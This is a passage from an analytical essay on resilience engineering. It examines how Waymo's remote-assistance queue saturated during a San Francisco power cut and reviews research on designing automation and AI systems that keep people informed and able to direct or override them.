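The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. A car can usually do this alone, but it sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service. They had worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

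### What happened on 20 December

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests to the assistants rose well above normal. The assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo stopped offering rides at about 5:55 PM and resumed the next day in most areas.

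City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, suggest that the trouble began earlier. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 PM found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. That car may have stopped for an unrelated reason, but city dispatchers were also calling Waymo's emergency hotline from about 3 PM.

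Two of the most serious cases came in the hour before Waymo suspended service. At 5:14 PM the city sent out an ambulance, but a disabled Waymo car blocked its path and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city immediately told robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car blocked one of the crews. A dispatcher phoned Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's chief executive about a car that was keeping a fire truck from a fire on the same street (Mass Transit, 2026).

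Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after the suspension. The suspension stopped new pickups, but cars already on the road still had to get to a depot or a parking place. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the city's supervisors in March that the company hadn't immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

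Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car apparently couldn't continue without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so, people had to fetch it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later gave the number of stops as the number of cars when it wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

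Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Even if every stop had been at a dark light, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four successful crossings. The cars therefore handled most junctions well. But a car that stops in the middle of a junction also holds up everyone behind it, so a minority of failures could badly disrupt traffic.

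The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle in seven of them, once for 41 minutes. City officials believe the real number was higher, because their staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. They also accept that they can't fully separate the trouble the cars caused from the trouble the power cut would have caused anyway.

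### An invented example of saturation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a service can run well for hours and then stop working. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and ten helpers, and a helper needs 30 seconds to answer a request. Each helper can answer 120 requests an hour, so together they can answer 1,200.

On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every two hours of driving. The 800 cars send 400 requests an hour, which keeps the helpers busy a third of the time, so a car almost always gets an answer at once.

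When the traffic lights fail, each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. If no car had to wait for help, the cars would send more than 7,000 requests an hour, about six times the 1,200 that the helpers can answer. But waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. The helpers need 40 minutes to answer one request from each of the 800 cars, so each car spends six minutes of every 40 driving and about 34 waiting.

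By the same reasoning, whenever requests come often enough to keep the helpers fully busy, the wait is roughly 40 minutes minus the time a car drives between requests.

| Driving time between requests | Helpers' time in use | Wait, including the answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 33% | about 30 seconds | 3 |
| 1 hour | 67% | about 30 seconds | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 10 minutes | 200 |
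| 20 minutes | 100% | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 6 minutes | 100% | 34 minutes | 680 |

The sharp change begins when each car sends a request about every 40 minutes, because 800 cars then send 1,200 requests an hour. When the rate doubles from one request every two hours to one every hour (the first two rows), a manager who watched only the waiting times would see no difference, although the company has already used up half of its spare capacity. If the rate doubles again, to one request every half hour, a quarter of the fleet is standing still.

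Hiring more helpers reduces the wait less than one might expect. With 20 helpers instead of ten, a car that requests help every six minutes still waits about 14 minutes, and the company would need more than 60 helpers to eliminate the queue. Making the cars request help less often would be much cheaper.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 80 in the example. Nobody outside the company can calculate where its own sharp change begins, because that also depends on how often cars request help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven self-driving companies he questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

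Ordinary days are also a misleading guide to staffing because cars normally send requests about unrelated problems, such as a parked lorry in one place and a closed lane across town, and these are spread over the day. The power cut caused hundreds of cars to send the same question on the same evening.

### The theory of graceful extensibility

In his 2018 theory of graceful extensibility, Woods tries to describe this kind of problem in general terms, with ten short statements about any unit that has to adapt to events, from a single person to a whole company.

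The theory assumes that every unit has a finite capacity to adapt, and that events exceeding this capacity will keep happening, however well people plan. A unit therefore has to manage the risk of saturation, because it can't eliminate it. Woods watches mainly for this risk, whereas a conventional safety analyst would concentrate on how often each part fails. In the invented company, a manager would compare the helpers' spare time with the requests likely to arrive in the next hour. Woods adds that a unit performs differently near saturation than far from it, and that units usually misjudge how much capacity they have.

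The theory also holds that no unit can manage this risk alone, so neighbouring units have to lend it capacity as the risk grows. Neighbours can also reduce each other's capacity. In San Francisco, firefighters and other city workers lent Waymo capacity by moving some of its cars. But Waymo also reduced the city's capacity. Dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that responders had become "a default roadside assistance".

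The city had little capacity to spare. Its emergency line received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department rose from a usual 507 to 801. This is a problem for Woods's remedy, because a power cut or an earthquake overloads neighbouring units at the same time. Help has to come from outside the disaster area or be reserved in advance. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

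Only some of the theory is testable. The claim that capacity is finite is close to a truism, and no evidence could refute the claim that surprises will keep happening, since one could follow even a quiet decade. But a company can test whether its performance changes sharply near saturation by sending its assistants more and more simulated requests. It can test whether managers misjudge the fleet's capacity by asking them how many dark junctions it can handle and then running a drill to check. A city could hold emergency drills with and without an agreement to lend staff, and compare the delays.

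The claim that no unit can manage alone is too strong for this case, because Waymo could have prevented much of the queue by itself. The next surprise will probably be different, as a supporter of the theory might answer, but that defence relies on the part of the theory that nobody can test.

### Warnings before the queue

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the stoppage on how Waymo managed its operations rather than on the software in the cars. The timeline supports his view. At about 3 PM Waymo began calling some cars back to their depot because its own buildings had lost power, so it knew about the power cut almost three hours before it suspended service.

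The hotline had also failed before. During an emergency in June 2025, city dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. Waymo says it is now adapting its confirmation checks to the current size of its fleet. This resembles the pattern Woods and Branlat describe as getting stuck in an outdated approach, although there is no evidence that anyone at Waymo explained the warnings away.

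### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

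The second change should be more effective in another power cut, because it removes most of the requests instead of answering them faster. In resilience engineering terms, it adds robustness against an event that Waymo now expects. The alert is closer to what Woods recommends, since it warns of approaching saturation, but it covers only one kind of request, and a flood or an earthquake would produce different ones.

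Dropping the check also removes a safeguard that Waymo once considered necessary. The effect on safety depends on how often assistants stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo hasn't published. Assistants can also cause mistakes. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

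### What regulators did in 2026

Waymo at first refused to tell the CPUC how many times its cars had stopped, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes. It claimed the figures were confidential, then released them three weeks later. San Francisco still doesn't know where the cars stopped or for how long. The city asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans suited to their fleet size and practise them with the city.

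California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether robotaxis may use public roads, adopted new rules in April. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. They must also report vehicles that become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of their fleets.

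These rules address the failures of 20 December, but a company might answer every call within 30 seconds for a year and still fail in the next power cut, when many people call at once. Regulators would need to test the hotline under heavy load. The limit on fleet size could do more to prevent saturation, because fewer cars send fewer requests.

The CPUC has done less about emergencies so far. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal by one of its commissioners, covers matters such as permits and airports but has no section on emergency planning. In August the commission allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

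Waymo's cars have since had trouble in other unusual conditions. The company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were driving into flooded streets, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars whose software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that cars drove into construction zones again in November, after these corrections. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways until it shows that it has solved the problem. This supports the warning by Morey, Rayo and Woods that patching each known error leaves others behind, though in this case the patch also failed to fix the known error.

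Waymo handled a storm a week later somewhat better. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company reduced its fleet in advance and paused service around 11 AM. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, but the assistants and the city had less to deal with because fewer cars were on the road.

### "Stop safely" is also a plan

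Waymo's cars stopped because their designers considered waiting safer than guessing. That is usually right for a single car on a quiet street, but it depends on the car being able to stand without blocking anyone, an assistant answering soon, and few other cars nearby doing the same thing. In some places during the power cut, none of these conditions held.

Some companies also plan for a car to pull over if it can't reach an assistant. Engineers call this reaching a "minimal risk condition". Senator Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can pull over without the assistant's guidance. In heavy traffic, there may also be no room to do so.

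A collision in San Francisco in October 2023 showed that pulling over can be dangerous too. A robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. The robotaxi then pulled over, its standard manoeuvre after a collision, and dragged her along the road. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed its robotaxi service.

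Waymo's cars stood still when they should have moved, and the Cruise car made the opposite error. Saturation had nothing to do with the Cruise collision, and more remote staff would probably not have helped, because the car acted before anyone could advise it. A fallback has a competence envelope, like any other part of the system. In both cases the designers had prepared a fallback that suited most situations where something went wrong, but not the one that occurred.

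Neither fixed rule is safe after every collision, because a car that never moves will sometimes block an ambulance and one that always pulls over may drag somebody. Designers can make a fallback safer by having the car first check conditions such as whether anybody could be underneath it. They can't list every condition, so someone also needs to be able to reach the car and override it quickly.

### Low crash rates and brittleness

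Waymo defends its cars mainly by comparing them with human drivers. At the March hearing, a company representative said its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the company's wider figures as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

These are Waymo's own claims, and they depend on how it estimates the human crash rate for similar roads. But the differences would remain large even if that estimate were considerably wrong. If it were twice the true rate, an 82% reduction would become a 64% reduction.

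Journalists have checked parts of Waymo's record. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. In Los Angeles the number of accidents tripled in a year, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road. The analysis compares Waymo's crash rate with its own earlier rates, so it doesn't confirm the comparison with human drivers. A CNN investigation, summarised by Maxwell (2026) in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while causing new problems for emergency services.

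Waymo's service could be brittle even if its crash figures are correct. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, so a car that stands at a junction for an hour doesn't change it. If that car delays an ambulance by 40 minutes and the patient dies, the death isn't counted as a crash.

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. Suppose a city has 1,000 human drivers, and each of them blocks a street on one day in 1,000. That makes about one blocked street a day, which a single tow truck can clear. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis blocks no streets for 999 days and then 100 of them in one evening. Its average is a tenth as high, but the city can't clear 100 streets at once, especially during a power cut. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark junctions, but unlike the robotaxis, they don't all wait for an answer from the same small group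 of people.

The DMV's new reports of immobilised vehicles could show this difference if companies record when and where each car stopped. A single total for the 1,000 days would make the robotaxis in this example look ten times better than the human drivers.

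## Designing machines to work in a team with people

Many of the failures described so far arose from how people and machines worked together, rather than from either alone. The pilots of the 737 MAX couldn't see which system was moving the stabiliser, and San Francisco's dispatchers spent hours on the phone trying to get stopped Waymo cars out of the way. Resilience engineers and their colleagues in robotics have tried to turn such problems into requirements that designers can meet.

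### What a team player has to do

Two people carrying a sofa downstairs usually manage without a written plan, because each can guess what the other will do next, either can call a halt, and anyone who is losing their grip says so. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) is about what a machine would need to work with people in this way.

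Teamwork rests on an agreement that some researchers call the Basic Compact. The partners agree, usually without saying so, to work towards shared goals, to relax their own short-term aims when necessary, to clear up misunderstandings and to give notice before they drop out. A machine can meet part of this agreement by signalling that it is about to fail. The autopilot of the 747 over the Pacific gave its crew no warning that it was nearing the limit of the corrections it could make.

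The partners also need to be able to predict each other, because neither can plan its next step without some idea of the other's. Klein and colleagues point out that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. For example, if a program keeps rearranging its menus to suit a user's habits, the user can't get used to the layout.

Directability means that people can change what the machine is doing when conditions or priorities change. Policies are one way to provide it. They are limits that people can set and change while the system runs, without rewriting its code. For example, a company might forbid a coding agent to delete anything on a live system, then lift the ban for an hour of maintenance.

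A machine should also make its status and intentions obvious, including its current target, what it will do next and how close it is to its limits. This contradicts the common advice that good automation should be barely noticeable. An autopilot that quietly compensates for ice on one wing is pleasant to fly with until it can no longer compensate. But an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound either too early, so people learn to ignore it, or too late. Klein and colleagues ask how a machine could determine when to warn people, but they don't have a general answer.

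This coordination takes time and effort, so each partner has to limit the work it creates for the others. During an army exercise the researchers observed, an important event appeared on the staff's shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell from the display whether one of his officers had noticed the event, so he phoned to check, which was an aide's work.

These requirements come from research on human teams and from problems with earlier automation, not from a test in which teams with such machines did better. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, adopted several of them in a report. This shows that the requirements are influential, but not that they are effective.

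### An agent that needed less and less help

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on what happens to a team as its software member becomes more autonomous. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played a computer game with a software agent. Each pair had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither partner could see the other, and each could see only the blocks in its current room.

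The agent never made a mistake and remembered every block it had seen. It reported when it had finished a task, but nothing else. Every student played with four versions of it.

| Version | What the student told the agent | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each small step, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Larger steps, such as going to and entering a particular room | Nothing |
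| 3 | Which colour to find or deliver | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | To start | Everything |

The more autonomous the agent was, the less demanding the students ranked it and the fewer commands they gave it. But they also felt less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were very unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose the team needs a red block and then a blue one, and the student is already carrying the red one. With version 3, the student knows the agent is going for the blue block, having sent it there. With version 4, the student has to guess whether the agent has gone for the blue block, and may fetch a second one. The two players held blocks of the same colour almost exclusively in version 4, and the agent also blocked the student from entering a room far more often in that version. The teams lost ten blocks by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them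 in the wrong order, five of them in version 4 and three in version 1.

The effect on speed is much less clear. Average completion time improved with autonomy and then got worse again, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). They add that 83% of the students were not fastest with version 4, but 75% would be expected if the four versions made no difference. The agent spent much less time idle as it became more autonomous, yet the teams got no more done.

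Most students preferred version 3, and 63% thought it made the best team, compared with 17% for version 4. One explained that version 3 was "automatic, but still have control".

The experiment supports the modest claim that an agent can do its own task flawlessly and still hinder its partner. It doesn't show whether the cause was the agent's autonomy or its lack of communication. The researchers deliberately gave the agent no way to tell the student what it was carrying, and it could choose a colour by itself only in version 4, so some duplicated work was almost inevitable. They could have added a fifth version that was as autonomous as the fourth but announced each block it went to fetch. If the confusion had disappeared, designers would not need to choose between autonomy and teamwork.

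### Coactive design

Much the same group of researchers later published *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which gives a method for working out what information a person and a machine need to exchange. The method starts from interdependence, the ways in which partners rely on each other during a shared task. Some of these are necessary, as when a robot can't lift a heavy box alone. Others are only useful, as when one partner warns the other to watch their step. A designer who aims for maximum autonomy will try to remove the necessary kind and probably never think of the useful kind.

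The designer breaks the task into small steps and asks, for each step, who could do it, how reliably, and who could help. For example, a robot may be able to steer around obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive over one. A person could often tell from a picture, so the robot has to send one (observability), do so whenever it is unsure (predictability), and act on the answer (directability).

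A researcher called Fong had built a robot like this by 2001. It sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer, and if nobody answered in time, it made the decision itself, whereas Waymo's cars waited for an answer. Neither rule suits every situation, but a designer who works through the steps at least has to consider what happens when the helper is busy.

The method's best advertisement is a result from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where several of the method's inventors work, came first with 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up had 39.

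The team first tried to automate the hose pickup with a script, a recorded sequence of movements. This failed repeatedly, because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the script didn't let the operator check it either. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement. During the five hose runs in the competition, only half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed anyway, and the operator recovered from all of them.

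The team also kept an awkward control for moving each joint of the arm separately. Operators used it for only 1% of arm commands, but without it, three of the five hose runs would have failed. An engineer who looked only at how often each control was used would probably have removed it.

The victory is encouraging, but it wasn't a controlled test of the method, because the teams also differed in skill, software and experience. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method. A fair comparison would give similar teams the same robot and teach the method to only half of them.

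### Fourteen heuristics and a stress test

More recent work tries to make these ideas easier to use and measure. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) condenses about 120 articles into fourteen rules of thumb for designers. The rules cover how people notice events, make sense of them, look at them from different perspectives, adapt, and coordinate with the machine. One rule, which the A320's indirect mode changes would have broken, is that a display should always make clear the automation's current mode and what would cause it to change.

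Designers have tried the heuristics only as a checklist. Eight practitioners used an early version to assess five designs, and thirteen others then used a revised version to assess two technologies each. Jalaeian and colleagues changed the wording after each round. They say researchers still need to test the heuristics in practice, so nobody yet knows whether products that follow them fail less often.

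Two of the heuristics call for explanations of how the automation reaches its results, but Morey and Rayo's own study of nurses found that highlighting relevant data next to a misleading prediction made no significant difference. The highlights didn't fully explain the algorithm's reasoning, but the result suggests that putting more information on a screen may not be enough.

Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposed a way to compare designs. Researchers measure how well people do a task, make the AI's advice worse, and then measure how much of their performance people keep and how quickly they recover. Joint activity testing also varies the quality of the AI, but Liu's framework adds measures of recovery over time and of each person's performance before the advice got worse.

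Liu reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In one of them, 100 people chose chess moves with the help of an AI whose accuracy changed after 20 moves. For one group, it fell from 80% to 20%. That group chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten moves before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. The two later figures are 30% and 47% of the starting level, so on average people kept about 38% of their earlier performance. The moves they first thought of, before seeing the advice, did not show the same drop in quality. The test was harsh, since few companies would keep using an AI that was wrong four times out of five, but it shows how slowly people can change a habit of following advice.

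People can score well when an AI gives bad advice by ignoring all its advice, so that score alone isn't enough to show resilience. In a study of art judgements, people were right 51% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 34% afterwards on five cases where the AI was wrong. Those who held up best on these cases tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some had probably ignored the AI throughout. A designer could therefore make users look more resilient by making them distrust the AI. Liu recommends always reporting how much people gain from good advice as well.

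In another of the studies, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but no better at resisting wrong advice. Such training may be a poor substitute for better design. Liu has tried his measures on old data, but so far he has only proposed using them to compare two interfaces.

### Redesigning the flight planner

The flight-planning computer in Layton and colleagues' experiment treated weather forecasts as certain and suggested a route between two severe storms. To meet the requirements above, it would need to show pilots what a forecast error would mean for that route. A general warning that forecasts can be wrong would not be enough, because the pilots already knew that.

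Suppose the gap between the storms is 30 miles wide and forecasts are often wrong by 10 miles. The planner could shade the area each storm would cover if its edge were 10 miles further out. The gap on the screen would shrink to 10 miles, and a route through the middle would pass only five miles from the shaded area on either side.

The planner can't detect that today's forecast is wrong. One of the 2025 heuristics addresses this problem by requiring displays to help people notice when the automation's model no longer matches the world, even if the automation hasn't detected the mismatch. The planner could overlay the current radar picture with the forecast made an hour ago for the present moment. A pilot who sees that the storm is already 15 miles from its predicted position has good reason to doubt the prediction for the next hour.

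Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest looking for such problems before building the system. Their method includes asking whether a system takes account of how uncertain its inputs are. They illustrate the method with an invented AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If its advice keeps changing or takes too long to understand, a busy controller may start to ignore it or follow it without understanding it. They haven't tested the method on a real system.

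When and how the planner offers advice also matters. Jalaeian and colleagues rank automation by how assertive it is, from displaying information neutrally, through highlighting, recommending and interrupting, to taking control. They advise using as little assertiveness as the situation allows. The original planner recommended a route before the pilot had looked at the weather. A better one might start by showing the storms and their margins of error, and recommend a route only on request. If new radar data later showed the gap closing, it should interrupt early enough for the pilot to act. If the last place to turn away is ten minutes ahead and a pilot needs six minutes to agree a new route with air traffic control, the alert has to come within the next four. To avoid the changing advice that Larwood and colleagues describe, the planner could replace its suggestion only if the new route was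 better by a clear margin.

Pilots using the original planner could redirect it by setting limits on predicted turbulence and rain. These limits were little help in Texas, because the predictions were the problem. A pilot should be able to tell the planner to stay at least 20 miles from any storm, to assume that the northern storm will drift south, or to find the best route to the west. The pilot should also be able to move one part of a route and let the planner recalculate the rest. The planner has to keep following these instructions when the next forecast arrives, so the pilot doesn't have to repeat them.

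This redesign might still fail if shading covers most of the map, because pilots may take long, unnecessary detours or learn to ignore the shading. Researchers could test this by giving one group of pilots the old planner and another group the new one, with the same mixture of good and bad forecasts.

### A human in the loop

A much more common remedy is to keep the machine as it is and put a "human in the loop", a person who approves its output or can override it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, stop it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

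The requirement doesn't apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Article 14, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

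Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules of this kind demand oversight that people can't perform. He argued that they also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

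Several experiments support his first point. The participants in the nurse study couldn't reliably recognise wrong predictions, and few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Knowing about automation bias probably wouldn't have helped the flight-planning pilots either, since they believed they were checking the computer.

When such oversight fails, the nearest operator can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame and protecting the technology and the company behind it. An employee who approves 300 automated decisions a day can't examine each one properly, but after an accident the company can still say that a person made the decision. Amazon's explanation of its AI incidents as user errors shows how naturally this happens, even if the users did make mistakes.

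Jalaeian and colleagues warn that people who are too busy to influence the automation will still be blamed for what it does. But they also write that people are always responsible for the outcome, even when the automation is in control, and conclude that people must be able to take full control. If a company holds people responsible without giving them that control, it creates a moral crumple zone.

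Defenders of Article 14 can reasonably reply that it requires manufacturers to make effective oversight possible, rather than only telling operators to be careful. If people can't oversee a system, it breaks the rule, and Green's evidence becomes a reason to keep it off the market. An imperfect check can also be worth having. The intensive-care physicians in Festor and colleagues' experiment said they would stop most unsafe recommendations, and DynamoDB's record stayed empty until engineers stepped in.

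The strength of this reply depends on what proof regulators accept. If a manufacturer only has to show a stop button and a page in the manual, Green is right. If the manufacturer must show that ordinary users under a normal workload catch most of the serious errors, the article would require much of what Klein and colleagues asked for in 2004. Joint activity testing or Liu's stress test could provide that proof.

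### How much is known, and the cost in speed

There is very little evidence that designs of this kind reduce failures in everyday use. None of the studies in this section compared failure rates in a working hospital, cockpit or company before and after somebody adopted the requirements. The strongest controlled result is for the blood-bank critic, which reduced errors in test cases. The CONCERN trial involved real patients, but it compared a warning system with usual care, not with a warning system of a different design. The requirements are plausible because they address ways in which many systems have failed, but that doesn't prove that meeting them prevents failures.

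It is also uncertain how much they slow a team down. The winning team in the robot competition paused its scripts an average of nine times per hose run to check them and made seven corrections. It still finished with more time left than six of the other eight teams in the published results, although it may have been fast for other reasons.

A pause is worthwhile if it prevents a longer delay. If each of the nine pauses took 20 seconds, they would add three minutes to each run. If an unnoticed failure wasted ten minutes, the pauses would save time overall as long as they prevented at least one failure in every three runs. But a pause that people click through without thinking takes time and prevents almost no failures. Users of Claude Code approved nearly every request for a single action but rejected many whole plans. Asking for approval less often, and about something worth judging, may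 therefore be faster and safer. The students' preference for choosing colours and leaving the rooms to the agent also suggests this.

Some machines have to act too quickly for anyone to approve or correct each step. Designers can still keep them directable by limiting what they can do. The redesigned MCAS acts without a pilot's approval, but it can no longer move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the control column.

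## Automation that made work safer, and the critics of resilience engineering

Most of the evidence so far comes from accidents, outages and experiments in which people received bad advice. But automation also prevents harm, sometimes by overruling the person in charge. Critics of resilience engineering argue that the field neglects such cases, uses vague ideas and relies too much on people to improvise.

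### Safer airliners

Flying has become much safer as airliners have become more automated. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) groups jets into four generations by their technology and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. The averages date from around 1981 for the first generation, around 2008 for the second, and 2025 for the other two.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
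|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that limit what pilots can make the aircraft do | 0.04 |

In July 2026 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, reported four fatal accidents on 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, down from ten accidents and a rate of 0.27 in 2024. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because a single crash killed 260 people. This fits Woods's claim that large collapses make up a greater share of failures as average performance improves, but one crash in one year is not enough to establish a trend.

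Airbus isn't a neutral source, since its own aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. It also left out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people, because investigators haven't yet established the cause. Including it would raise the fourth generation's rate only slightly. A bigger problem is that the figures for the first two generations come from earlier decades, when training and regulation were also worse. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because both figures cover the same ten years, although different airlines may have flown the two generations.

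The types of crash that declined are better evidence that automation helped. Fatal accidents in which the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent per flight in third-generation aircraft, which can warn of high ground ahead, than in the second generation. Fatal losses of control were 91% less frequent in the fourth generation, whose computers can prevent a stall, than in the third. Airbus also credits regulation, safety culture and training, but these alone would probably have reduced different types of accident by more similar amounts.

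Airliners also operate in unusually orderly surroundings, with published routes, prepared runways and controllers who keep aircraft apart. Their stall protection depends on reliable airspeed readings, and when Air France 447 lost those readings, its computers switched the protection off. Pilots still plan around the weather, check the automation and deal with its faults.

The accident rate therefore measures how well people and automation perform together. It rules out the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. Few resilience engineers make that claim, but the FAA's review team in the 1990s expected more accidents if nobody acted.

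### A system that takes control from fighter pilots

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. According to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of crash.

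Since 2014 the Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent aircraft from crashing into the ground. The system compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it takes control and pulls the aircraft up.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because it is older, and adds that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Both organisations helped to develop the system. A count of saves doesn't show how many equipped aircraft still hit the ground, so it can't confirm the 98% figure. But some of the saves are hard to dispute. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada test range.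 The system began pulling one aircraft up at about 2,600 feet and the other at about 4,000 feet. Both pilots regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and helped to complete the recovery.

Like the original MCAS, Auto GCAS can move the controls without a command from the pilot, but its job is much narrower. According to Air Combat Command, one of the system's design rules is that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Pulling up is almost always the right response at that moment, and the system needs control only briefly. Pilots also know about it and can override it, according to Defence Blog.

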